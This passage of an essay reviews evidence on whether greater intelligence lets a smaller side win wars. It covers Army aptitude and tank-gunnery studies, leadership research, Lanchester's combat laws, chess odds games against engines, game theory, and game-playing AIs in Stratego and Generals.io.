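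Other researchers could not repeat the result. Scott Graham, who worked for the Army's research institute, describes their attempts in *Assessing the Impact of Mental Category on Simulated Tank Gunnery Performance* (1989). Army analysts found no correlation between AFQT and gunnery at Grafenwöhr in 1985 or 1987, and the West Point group found none in the 1987 data either. Graham thinks the later scores were the problem. In Scribner's year, the range was new to every crew and the standards were tougher. In later years, crews knew the range and could fire again if they failed.

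Graham's explanation could be an excuse for a fluke, but separate evidence suggests the later scores were poor measures of skill. Another researcher found no correlation between crews' daytime and nighttime scores. If a crew's daytime shooting doesn't predict its nighttime shooting, an aptitude test has little chance of predicting either. Graham's explanation would also mean that intelligence helped most when the situation was unfamiliar to everyone, as war often is, but one year's firing is weak evidence for that.

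The Army then ran an experiment. Graham, Leet and colleagues (1989), in *Soldier Performance Research Project*, sorted 120 M1 tank commanders and 120 drivers from five divisions into four groups: Categories I and II together, IIIA, IIIB and IV. They paired commanders with drivers so that each combination of groups occurred about equally often. Trained stand-ins served as gunner and loader in every crew.

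Each crew prepared its tank for battle and drove a 15-kilometre course at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Along the way, the crew met mock Soviet tanks and had to cross a minefield during a simulated missile attack. The loader "died" partway through. Near the end the gunner and commander "died" too, and the driver had to get the tank away and report the losses alone. Observers scored the crew yes or no on 125 items.

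Crews with Category IV commanders scored 43 percent and took 45 minutes to finish, while crews with Category I or II commanders scored 53 percent and took 37 minutes. On a measure combining speed and accuracy, the Category IV commanders performed at 67 percent of the top group's level. Their reported map positions were off by an average of 1.3 kilometres, compared with 0.7 for the top group. Brighter drivers also helped, by about the same amount whatever the commander's category.

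This is good evidence that mental ability improves performance in a tank. The commanders had served for 11 years on average, so most had taken the aptitude test about a decade earlier. The Army wanted the results to support its case for high-scoring recruits, but wishful thinking is less likely to affect a yes-or-no checklist than a general rating.

The two men's AFQT scores together explained 19 percent of the variation between crews. The crew's division alone explained 16 percent, and a written test of job knowledge explained 26 percent. These figures overlap because soldiers with higher AFQT scores also tend to know their jobs better. A second test, in linked tank simulators, found a smaller gap of about 13 percent between the top and bottom groups of commanders. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they engaged targets in that test.

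Category IIIA commanders performed 96 percent as well as the top group on speed and accuracy combined. Extra intelligence may stop helping once a tank commander is a little above average. But the experiment can't show whether a brilliant commander would have beaten a bright one, because the top group included everyone from the 65th percentile to the 99th.

### Aiming, choosing and working in teams

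Graham also tested 547 trainees on a gunnery simulator in which the computer acted as a perfect commander. Trainees in Categories I and II hit 14 percent more targets than those in Category IV and fired about two seconds sooner. When Graham put these figures into a model of a tank battle, the Category IV gunners performed 73 percent as well as the top group. An army with Category IV gunners would therefore need roughly 11 tanks to match eight with gunners from the top group. Estimates of how much equipment would offset lower ability are unusual, and this one covers only shooting.

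Shooting may not depend mainly on general intelligence. In *Assessing the Impact of Psychomotor and Leadership Selection Tests* (1989), Graham gave 479 trainees four narrower tests about two and a half months before they used a gunnery simulator. Two were written tests, in which they mentally rotated pictures and found routes through mazes, and two were computer tests, in which they kept a cursor on a moving box. Their combined scores had a correlation of 0.54 with gunnery (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), compared with 0.34 for their general aptitude score. Adding the general score to the four tests raised the correlation only to 0.55.

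The two written tests had a correlation of 0.40 with gunnery, and a defender of premise 2 can fairly say that rotating pictures in one's head is part of intelligence. But following a box with a cursor, which is a skill of hand and eye, had a correlation of 0.46. *Validation of Psychomotor and Perceptual Predictors of Armor Officer M-1 Gunnery Performance* describes a similar set of tests on 95 new tank officers, so the Army was interested in these skills among officers too. Practice also had a large effect. When forty trainees from an accelerated course for promising soldiers took the gunnery test before and after 14 more hours in the simulator, their hit rate rose from 71 to 84 percent.

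Operating an air defence missile involves more choices. In *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992) studied operators of the Patriot, which shoots down aircraft, in simulated battles where they had to decide which threats came first and avoid wasting missiles. According to RAND's review, their model predicted that a Category I operator would destroy 53 of a possible 78 attackers and let through 10 hits on the places he was defending, while a Category IV operator would destroy 42 and let through 14. Moving up one category was worth at least as much as another year of experience.

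This is the most direct support for premise 2 among the studies of ordinary soldiers, because these operators were making decisions under time pressure. The advantage was useful but limited, since even the Category I operators let through more than a third of the possible hits.

Mental ability also helped teams. RAND's review describes an experiment in which three-person signal teams had to get a communications system working within a time limit. The predicted chance of success was 63 percent for a team whose average AFQT score was in the middle of Category IIIA, and 47 percent for a team in the middle of IIIB. The average predicted success better than the highest or lowest individual score in the team. But in Aharon Tziner and Dov Eden's 1985 study of Israeli tank crews, crews of three high-ability men did even better than the sum of their abilities would suggest, and crews of three low-ability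 men did even worse. That study, however, measured performance by the commanders' opinions.

### Why the findings are inconsistent

Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek reviewed this literature in 2019 for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government. *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality* concludes that the AFQT "sometimes predicts better performance of some tasks". Some studies found that ships and aircraft were in better condition when their maintenance crews had higher scores, but others found no link. The evidence on training is much stronger, because researchers have often studied it with controlled experiments. Most of the research on aptitude is also old.

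The main difficulty is a selection effect. Suppose the military assigns people to jobs by adding up their intelligence and their grit. People with the highest totals become pilots, people with middling totals become mechanics, and the rest are rejected. A mechanic with low intelligence must then have a lot of grit, or he would have been rejected, and a very intelligent mechanic must have little grit, or he would be a pilot. If grit matters more than intelligence for fixing engines, the least intelligent mechanics will be the best ones. Someone who compared mechanics' test scores with their repairs would conclude that intelligence makes them worse at the job, even though it helps every one of them.

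This may explain why test scores sometimes seem to stop mattering as soldiers gain experience. In one set of job tests that CBO cites, tank crewmen in Categories I and II scored 73 in their first two years, and those in Category IV scored 62. Among men with more than five years' service, the Category IV men were slightly ahead, 82 to 77. The slower learners may have caught up. But many soldiers had left the Army by then, and a Category IV man who had stayed in the job was probably good at it for reasons the test didn't measure.

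The same effect should be much stronger among generals, who have been through decades of selection. An officer who reaches high command with a modest test score is likely to have unusual nerve, energy or charm. So the weak link between class rank at West Point and later success as a corps commander doesn't show whether intelligence matters in that job. Even if it does, an army choosing among its existing generals would gain little by looking up their old marks.

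### Officers

There is less evidence on officers, partly because the US Army doesn't give them all the same test. Gerras and Wong (2016), in *America's Army*, explain that some officers enter with a score from the enlisted soldiers' test and others with one from a college entrance exam. About 28 percent enter through college training programmes that require only a modest grade average. These officers are less likely to receive above-average reports and less likely to be chosen to command a battalion or brigade. Gerras and Wong, who taught at the US Army War College, take this as a sign that brighter officers are better officers.

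It's a weak sign because the comparison group includes West Point graduates, who have four years of military education and many friends in the Army. Reports and promotions also depend on the opinions of superiors, who may favour people with backgrounds like their own.

Matthew Cancian, a former Marine artillery officer, wanted the Army to test its officers too but thought the evidence for doing so was poor. In a reply, *Is the Smartest Officer the Best Officer?* (2016), he points out that the study behind that evidence expressly declined to argue that officers with scholarships were more talented. He had better data from the Marines, who had given all their officers an aptitude test that stayed the same over the years. The officers' scores had fallen for 35 years, apparently because far more people now go to college, so a degree is a weaker sign of ability than it once was.

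If officers' intelligence has a large effect in war, Marine units should have become worse led over those 35 years, other things being equal. Cancian offers no evidence that they did, and such evidence would be hard to find because training, equipment and enemies all changed in the same period. Tufts Now's *Brainpower on the Battlefield* (2015) describes a conversation he had in Afghanistan. After seven months of fighting insurgents, he remarked to another officer that it had been nothing like the field manual. The officer said he hadn't read it and didn't need a book to tell him what to do. This lack of curiosity may be a failing, but officers with high test scores can have it too.

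### Leaders in general

Psychologists have studied intelligence and leadership mostly outside war. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between the two, after correcting for measurement error and for the narrow range of ability among people who become leaders. Without the correction for range, it was 0.21. If both qualities follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.27 means that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen leaders would be the better leader about 59 percent of the time. Judge and colleagues call the relationship considerably weaker than researchers had thought.

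*In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (University of Florida, 2004) reports that nearly 95 percent of the measures of intelligence came from written tests. The rest were people's impressions of how clever a leader was, and these correlated more strongly with leadership than the tests did. The halo effect would produce this result, which is a reason to distrust historians' remarks about the brilliance of winning generals.

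The correlation also depended on leaders' stress and on how much they told others what to do. Judge and colleagues take this as support for cognitive resource theory, which holds that intelligence helps leaders most when they are calm and give clear directions. Commanders in war give many directions but are seldom calm, so 0.27 could be too high or too low for them.

Above a certain level, more intelligence may hurt a leader's standing. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton (2017) gave a short intelligence test to 379 mid-level managers in multinational companies and asked people who worked with them to rate their leadership. The ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. In 1985, Simonton had predicted a peak at about 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the leader's group, because he thought people can't follow the reasoning of a leader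 who is much more intelligent than they are.

The study measured how leaders seemed to others, so it bears more on premise 4, that people carry out the leader's decisions, than on whether those decisions were good. It also included fairly few managers far above the peak, so the decline is less certain than the rise. A general mostly explains his plans to a staff of experienced officers, and if they are more intelligent than average, his own peak should be higher. He could also have a plainer-spoken deputy explain them.

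### Estimates for famous soldiers and presidents

Since few great commanders took an intelligence test, psychologists have tried to estimate their scores from biographies. The best-known attempt is *The Early Mental Traits of Three Hundred Geniuses* (1926) by Catharine Cox, a psychologist at Stanford University. Cox collected what biographers had recorded about the early lives of 301 eminent people born between 1450 and 1850. She and other raters then estimated each person's IQ twice, first from achievements up to age 17 and then from achievements up to age 26. Soldiers averaged about 115 and 125, the lowest of all her occupational groups, while philosophers averaged some 30 points higher.

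Much of this gap probably comes from the method. The raters could score Latin verse that a child had written, but they usually had no evidence of how well a child led other boys. When the record was thin, they stayed close to the average of 100. Copernicus got only about 105 for his childhood because almost nothing is known of it. Little was recorded about the early life of André Masséna, one of Napoleon's best marshals, except his service as a cabin boy, and his estimate was about 100. Cox knew that poor records lowered her estimates and published corrected ones, but the corrections could not supply the missing evidence.

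Even perfect estimates of intelligence would not show whether the more intelligent side has an advantage in war. Cox's list included only people who had become famous, so she could compare successful soldiers with successful philosophers but not with failed generals. At most, her figures are weak evidence that becoming a famous soldier takes less bookish ability than becoming a famous philosopher.

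In 2006 Simonton estimated the IQs of 42 American presidents. He began with Cox's figures for eight of them and added ratings of "intellectual brilliance" for 39 and of openness to new experience for 32. He then used the statistical relationships among these scores to fill in the missing ones. The estimates correlated positively with historians' rankings of how well the presidents performed.

Raters judged the presidents' brilliance from personality descriptions with the names removed, so a famous name couldn't sway them. But the biographers who wrote the original descriptions knew who each president was and how his presidency had gone. Historians' rankings of presidents also don't measure success in war. In Simonton's earlier work, presidents ranked higher the more years they had led the country in wartime, so a long war could improve a president's rank more than a short one. Simonton's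 estimates also put John Quincy Adams at the top and Ulysses Grant, who had commanded the armies that won the Civil War, at the bottom. If Grant's low figure is right, it counts against a close link between intelligence and generalship. If it is wrong, the method failed for the president with perhaps the greatest military record.

### The Nuremberg defendants

We have actual test scores for one group of wartime leaders. In 1945 Gustave Gilbert, an American Army psychologist at the Nuremberg prison, gave a German version of a standard intelligence test to 21 leading Nazis awaiting trial. Their average IQ was 128, higher than that of about 97 percent of people. Hjalmar Schacht, who had run Germany's central bank, scored highest with 143. Hermann Göring, head of the air force, and Karl Dönitz, head of the navy, both scored 138. Erich Raeder, who had led the navy before Dönitz, scored 134, and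 the army's two senior staff officers, Wilhelm Keitel and Alfred Jodl, scored 129 and 127.

The scores are flawed, partly because the test compared each man with people his own age, which favoured older men such as Schacht, who was 68. But even if every score is ten points too high, these were clever men, and Germany lost the war completely.

Most of the Nazi leaders whom Gilbert tested at Nuremberg had high IQs, yet Germany lost, so clever leadership isn't enough to win. Intelligence may still help. Nobody gave the same test to Marshall, Churchill's generals or the Soviet high command, so we don't know which side had the more intelligent leaders. Hitler, who made Germany's most important decisions, died before Gilbert could test him. To judge whether intelligence helped Germany, we would have to compare it with a Germany run by less intelligent men, which might have lost sooner or might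 never have conquered enough to make so many enemies.

### From tank crews to high command

The careful studies cover sergeants, trainees and missile operators, but the claim about war concerns the people who direct it. Applying the studies' findings to those people requires an assumption about how the effect of intelligence changes with rank. One argument is that it grows, because a general's problems are more complicated than a gunner's. Horowitz and colleagues note that several studies found AFQT scores mattered more in more technical jobs, which fits this view.

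There are also reasons to expect the benefit of higher mental ability to shrink at high command. Nearly everyone who reaches that level is already well above average, and the Fort Knox commanders who were above average gained little from scoring even higher. An observer can measure how many metres off a tank commander's map reading is, but nobody can score a decision to open a second front that way. Leaders therefore can't practise such decisions and learn from their errors as a gunner does in a simulator. None of the tasks in these experiments involved choosing a war's aims.

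Armies could learn more by giving all new officers the same test and, twenty years later, comparing their scores with their performance in large wargames against thinking opponents. The US Army could not do this with the records Gerras and Wong describe, because more than a quarter of its officers had entered without an aptitude score.

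## How far better decisions can make up for smaller forces

In the Patriot simulations, operators with high test scores shot down more aircraft than operators with low scores, but everyone had the same missiles. The simulations therefore don't show that better decisions can offset fewer resources against an enemy who adapts, which is Premise 3. Testing that premise requires measuring how large a shortage of soldiers a given advantage in skill can offset. Nobody has measured this for real wars. The nearest substitutes are mathematical models of combat, and games in which one can count the pieces and rate the players.

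### Lanchester's laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the best-known model of combat in 1914. Imagine two forces, of *A* and *B* soldiers, shooting at each other in the open. Each soldier in the first force puts *a* enemies out of action per minute, and each soldier in the second puts out *b*. The forces then shrink at the rates

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

Multiply the first equation by *aA* and the second by *bB*, and both right-hand sides become −*abAB*. The two left-hand sides are therefore equal, which means that the quantity

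*aA*² − *bB*²

stays the same throughout the fight. If it is positive at the start, the second force runs out of soldiers first. This is the square law: a force's fighting strength is its effectiveness per soldier times the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs soldiers nine times as effective to fight evenly. A side with half the enemy's numbers, as in the offsetting claim, needs soldiers four times as effective. Differences in mental ability have much smaller effects. In the gunnery trials at Grafenwöhr, the equation for the M60 tank predicted about 1.75 times as many kills for crews with the highest test scores as for those with the lowest. The square root of 1.75 is 1.32, so if kills on a firing range are a fair measure of effectiveness, the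 widest gap in test scores that the Army would normally see makes up for being outnumbered by about four to three.

Lanchester also had a linear law, for soldiers who know only roughly where the enemy is and fire into the area. A larger force then has more men in that area who can be hit, so each side's losses are proportional to *A* × *B*. It follows that *aA* − *bB* stays constant. Under this law, a side outnumbered three to one needs to be only three times as effective to match its opponent.

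A general can also change who fights whom, and under the square law this can help more than better shooting. Suppose 100 soldiers meet 300 who are just as good. If they fight all 300 at once, they all die and kill only about 17. But if the 300 arrive in ten groups of 30, and the 100 can fight each group in turn, the 100 win with about 32 men left, because 100² − 10 × 30² = 1,000. With nine equal groups, the two sides wipe each other out. So a clever general can in principle beat three times his numbers, but only if the enemy lets him fight ten separate battles. An enemy who notices will bring his groups together. Under the linear law, splitting the enemy gives no advantage.

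Lanchester left out terrain, supply, fear and retreat, and assumed that every soldier fights all the time. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, tested his laws on 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944. Most lasted only two or three days, so the laws were more likely to fit them than long battles with many pauses. Under the square law, the larger side should lose fewer men than the smaller one, other things being equal. Under the linear law, the ratio of losses shouldn't depend on numbers. Fain found that the more a side outnumbered its enemy, the more men it tended to lose relative to that enemy, which fits neither law. An earlier analyst, D. Willard, had found the same in battles from 1618 to 1905, and remarked that, taken literally, the result implied that troops become deadlier as they suffer casualties.

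More likely, generals bring more men when they expect a hard fight. The pattern did reverse when Fain replaced raw numbers with estimates of each side's "combat potential", which included weapons, terrain, weather and sometimes morale and leadership. Even then, the estimates accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in the ratio of losses. Other studies did better. J. H. Engel got a reasonable fit to American casualties on Iwo Jima. The equations in a study of battles in Korea came within 1 to 13 percent of the actual casualties, but they had been forced to match the start and end of each battle.

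Troop numbers were also a poor guide to who won in both Fain's engagements and Willard's. Good decisions could therefore have mattered, and Fain concluded that tactics were important in determining results. But a smaller force can also win for reasons that take no great intelligence, such as defending fortified positions, which even a mediocre commander can order his men to dig. Fain roughly estimated that defenders in such positions killed at almost three times the attackers' rate.

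### Chess with missing pieces

In chess, a stronger player can give "odds" by starting the game without one of their pieces, which lets us measure how much material a given lead in skill is worth. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book warning about superintelligence, uses odds to explain what intelligence does. If the former world champion Magnus Carlsen gives you a rook, you will probably still lose, unless you are a chess master. The wider the gap in ability, the more pieces Carlsen can give away and still have an even game.

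In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal looked for the point where better decisions no longer make up for smaller forces. A chess player whose Elo rating is 400 higher than an opponent's should score about ten times as many points. The blogger, rated perhaps 1,100, played against Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated rating of 3,549. With equal forces, the Elo formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million.

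With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two extra bishops, titotal split the first four games evenly. With an extra rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and played about 30 more before winning one. titotal's method was to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), a full army is worth 39 points, so an extra queen gives a lead of 39 to 30, or 30 percent. After both sides have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the lead is 27 to 18, or 50 percent, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

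titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources will always be too great for any intelligence to overcome. That must be true in chess, since nobody can win with a bare king. But the experiment put the limit in the wrong place. Readers of the LessWrong copy, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, pointed out that Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent were as good as it is. It therefore seldom tries a trick that a perfect player would see through, even when a player rated 1,100 would fall for it. Strong humans do try such tricks. One reader noted that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had reached a rating of 2,500 on the site chess.com, a level typical of masters, while deliberately giving up his queen in every game.

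Volunteers working on another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since trained versions of it to play with missing pieces against people who make mistakes. The project's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that no grandmaster had ever lost an official match with an extra knight at 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds a move. The new version then beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial one, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Its *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, played 14 games with an extra knight, winning 1, drawing 7 and losing 6.

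Later matches used larger handicaps. On a chess forum, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, described Nakamura's matches against Leela (Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives results from slow games, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human only a knight. Scores in the table count a draw as half a point.

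| What Leela gave up | Human opponents | Speed | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Blitz | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | Slow | 22–9 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14–20 |

Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, was the only person to come out ahead in the last contest, though several other grandmasters tried. In Jerusalem, nobody with an extra rook beat Leela unless Stockfish rated their accuracy at 97 percent or more. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post by one of Leela's amateur opponents, compares playing Leela to "playing chess while tired".

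Leela's ability to win with fewer pieces depends heavily on the speed of the game. Playing without one of its rooks, it performed like a player rated about 2,900 in blitz but only about 2,300 in slow games, where its human opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2,400 would break even against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated about 2,600 with an extra knight. Time to think varies in war too, since a defending general has little of it in a surprise attack but may have months in a siege.

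How many rating points a piece is worth also depends on how good the weaker player is. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is near the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. It is worth about 600 points when Kaufman, rated about 2,400, plays someone rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 points among eight-year-olds, who constantly lose pieces by accident. Better players make better use of extra material. If the same is true of armies, better decisions make up for smaller numbers most when the larger army is badly led.

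Kaufman's figures support the claim about Carlsen, since most people who play chess are well below 1,800, but they support the offsetting claim much less. A rook is about an eighth of a chess army by the usual piece values, and Leela would have to give up its queen and both rooks to start with half an army. So in slow games against a strong opponent, a lead in skill wider than any between human masters makes up for the loss of roughly an eighth of an army. It makes up for far more against a beginner, but few wars are fought between sides that unequal in skill.

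Chess also differs from war in ways that could move the exchange rate in either direction. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and nobody can build new pieces or bring in an ally. titotal thinks that secrets, inventions and betrayals all favour the more intelligent side in the real world, but that resources can also be far more unequal there. A LessWrong reader argued that a clever side with few resources wouldn't start a fight on such terms, but would first hide, make alliances and gather strength. Most clever weak states probably behave this way, though a chess player has no such option.

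### Attacking north or south

Secrecy can protect the less intelligent side too. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability will break even in the long run against anyone, however clever. But they will also only break even against a fool who always picks rock. To do better, they have to guess what the fool will do, and then a cleverer opponent can exploit their guesses. Unlike Stockfish, Leela takes this risk against humans.

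Choosing at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy, and it works in contests that are less symmetrical than rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one of them. Each side must choose without seeing the other's choice. The attacker's chances of success are:

| | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
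|---|---|---|
| Attack north | 20% | 80% |
| Attack south | 60% | 20% |

If the defender always guards the north, because it is more vulnerable when unguarded, an attack in the south succeeds 60% of the time. If the defender always guards the south, an attack in the north succeeds 80% of the time. An attack on a guarded position succeeds 20% of the time. The defender can do better by choosing at random, guarding the north with probability 0.6 and the south with probability 0.4. An attack then has a 44% chance of success in either the north (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80%) or the south (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%).

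The attacker gets 44 percent either way. Because the defender chooses by rolling a die, a brilliant attacker who studies his character and past battles does no better than one who tosses a coin. The attacker can also guarantee himself 44 percent by attacking the north 40 percent of the time. Neither side can force a better result, so 44 percent is the value of the game.

Intelligence helps the attacker as soon as the defender makes a mistake. If the defender guards the north 70 percent of the time instead of 60, an attacker who notices can strike the south and succeed 48 percent of the time. If the defender always guards the north, the attacker can gain 16 percentage points over the value of the game. The size of the defender's mistake therefore limits how much the attacker can gain by thinking harder.

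Information can give an attacker a further advantage, even against a defender who chooses perfectly. If a spy in the defender's headquarters reports each roll of the die, the attacker can always attack the open sector. He then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 80% = 68%. A stupid attacker with this spy does much better than a brilliant attacker without one. If the defender finds out about the spy, he should stop rolling the die and always guard the north. The attacker then succeeds 60% of the time, which is the lowest rate the defender can achieve when his choice is not secret.

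A real general has no such table. He has to estimate the chances himself, and a more intelligent general may do this better. He may also find a third choice, such as a landing from the sea behind both sectors, which would change the game and its value. Mixed strategies protect a defender only against attacks he has thought of. They are also no substitute for troops. A defender with enough men to guard both sectors could hold the attacker to a 20 percent chance without rolling a die.

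### How much more memory a player needs

An attacker has many more chances to study the defender over a long war than in a single attack. People who try to act at random tend to fall into patterns that a cleverer opponent might learn. Game theorists have worked out how much cleverer the opponent needs to be to do this, though only for a precise and rather narrow definition of cleverness.

In some models of repeated games, each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. In every round, the machine makes the move assigned to its current state, and the opponent's move then determines its next state. A machine with more states can remember more and follow more complicated plans.

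Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that limited memory can change the outcome of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players always does better in a round by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they cooperated. If players with unlimited memory play a known number of rounds, each expects betrayal in the last round, therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the first. Machines with at least two states, but fewer states than there are rounds, cannot count to the last round. They can cooperate throughout, with neither player able to gain by switching to another machine within the limit. A lack of memory can therefore sometimes help both players, but in this game both can gain, unlike in a fight over a town that only one side can hold.

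In a 1993 paper, Elchanan Ben-Porath studied contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the two sides repeat the same game endlessly. Each side may choose its machine at random at the start, but the machine then follows its rules without further randomness. Ben-Porath proved that, as the number of states *n* in the weaker player's machine gets large, the stronger player's advantage shrinks to nothing unless the size of its machine grows exponentially with *n*. Having a hundred times as many states, or even *n*² or *n*³ states, is not enough.

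If the weaker machine has 100 states, *n*³ is a million, while 2 to the power *n* is about 10³⁰. (The proof concerns what happens as machines grow, so it doesn't give an exact threshold for 100 states, and the base of the exponential depends on the game.) With a large enough exponential lead, the stronger player can work out which machine it is facing and predict all its later moves. In the game of north and south, the best reply to an attacker who can do this is to guard the north every time. The extra memory therefore raises the attacker's success rate from 44 percent to 60 percent at most.

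This is reassuring for the less intelligent side only if it chooses its machine well. If a defender's machine alternates between north and south, its moves are predictable after one round, and an attacker with two states can exploit it. A defender who can choose at random each round, using the right probabilities, can hold the attacker to 44 percent without any memory, and this protects him better than a good memory would.

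### Poker, Stratego and Generals.io

Nobody has worked out perfect play for any hidden-information game as complicated as war, but we can find out how far human experts fall short of it by having them play strong programs. Programs beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017 and at multiplayer poker in 2019. In Texas hold'em, the usual form of the game, an opponent can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards, so a program can keep track of all of them.

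Stratego, a board game modelled on war, was much harder. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and sees what an enemy piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which learned by playing itself and aimed for a strategy that no opponent could exploit, the equivalent of the 60–40 die roll. It played as well as human experts, but not as well as the best humans.

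*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom some consider the best player ever, drawing four and losing one. It also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

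Ataraxos scored 85 percent against Niemeijer, counting draws as half. Chess between machines and people is more one-sided, since Stockfish's estimated rating is about 700 points above Carlsen's, which would mean a score of about 98 percent. But 85 percent is a huge lead by the standards of Stratego. Sokota and colleagues explain that good Stratego players have to randomise and take risks, so competent players beat top players more often than in chess, and margins between the best humans are very thin.

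Most of that lead must have come from Niemeijer's mistakes. Stratego gives both sides the same pieces, so a perfect player could count on only about half the points against another perfect player. Ataraxos also did not adapt to Niemeijer's habits, while he had three weeks to look for weaknesses in its play and earned a bonus for each win. A defender in the game of north and south can play perfectly with one die, but Stratego takes hundreds of decisions, and even its greatest player apparently makes enough errors for a program to win most of the time without adapting to him.

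Generals.io is closer to a campaign. Two players grow their armies by taking territory, and each sees only his own land and the squares next to it. Both move at the same time, every half second, and the first to capture the other's general wins. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a week on four graphics processors. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the public site. It beat one of the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 (74 percent) and the other by 32 to 18 (64 percent).

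The two best humans still won 26 and 36 percent of their games against a clearly better computer opponent, even though the half-second turns probably suited the computer more. One lucky guess about where the enemy is coming from can decide a game, because the winner of an early skirmish takes land that produces more soldiers. With that much guesswork, greater skill makes winning more likely but not certain, even when the forces start equal.

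The program also shows that intelligence and information are not fully separate in practice, because a player who can infer the enemy's location from information both sides can see gains some of what a spy would provide. Both players can see a scoreboard of each army's total size and land. Straka and colleagues examined one part of the network that seemed to track the enemy general's hiding place. After first contact, but before the program had seen the general, this part pointed to the correct block of nine squares on 32 percent of turns, compared with 1.6 percent for a random guess. They don't know whether the program used this part in choosing its moves.

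Ataraxos learned from 163 million practice games, and Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work where someone can build a fast and accurate simulator, but nobody has one for a war. Ataraxos's games also can't show how many soldiers an advantage in skill is worth, because both sides started with equal forces. But Straka and colleagues have released their simulator, so somebody could take troops away from the program until strong humans broke even with it, as Kaufman did with Leela's rooks and knights. That would be the first such measurement in a war game with hidden information.

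## How uncertainty in war limits what planning can achieve

Unforeseen events are a second limit on premise 3, the claim that better decisions can offset fewer resources. Unlike a chess player moving a knight, a general who orders a division to a crossroads can't be sure that it will arrive. Even with no enemy nearby, the guide may take the wrong road or a river may be in flood. Such events can spoil a good plan, as an enemy who adapts can, and past some point thinking harder may not help anyone foresee them.

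### Friction and genius

The classic account of this problem is *On War*, by Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. He describes a traveller who expects to cover two more stages of his journey by evening, but finds no good horses at the next station, then meets hills and bad roads, and is glad to reach miserable lodgings late at night. Clausewitz called the combined effect of such petty mishaps friction, and thought it separated real war from war on paper. An army has a great deal of friction because it consists of individuals, and even the least important man in a battalion can cause a delay.

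A plan that relies on many units arriving on time can be likely to fail even when each unit is usually punctual. Suppose a plan needs ten units to arrive on time, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of doing so. All ten will arrive on time only 35 percent of the time. A cleverer planner can't improve the roads, but might find a plan that needs only five units to be on time, which would work 59 percent of the time.

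Commanders also have to act on poor information. Clausewitz thought most reports in war were false, and that fear made them worse. In his chapter on genius, he estimated that uncertainty hides three-quarters of what a commander must base his actions on. By genius he meant a combination of abilities that lets someone act well under these conditions. He considered two of them indispensable: *coup d'oeil*, the quick recognition of a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or find only after long study, and resolution, the courage to take responsibility for acting on that truth.

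Only the first of these is close to intelligence. Clausewitz had often seen very clever people who lacked resolution, which he thought belonged to "a strong head rather than to a brilliant one". Some officers who were resolute in junior posts lost their resolution when promoted, because they now saw the dangers of a wrong decision.

Clausewitz did not think a fool could command an army. He wrote that an average mind may hit on the truth by accident, but that its weakness will show over many cases. He agreed with Napoleon that some of a general's problems were worthy of the mathematicians Newton and Euler. But a general may have only minutes to solve a problem using contradictory reports, whereas Newton could take years. If Clausewitz is right, extra intelligence does little for a commander who can't make up his mind. He based this view on experience rather than systematic data, though it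 is consistent with the psychologists' finding that intelligence helps leaders most when they are calm.

### Tolstoy's case against generals

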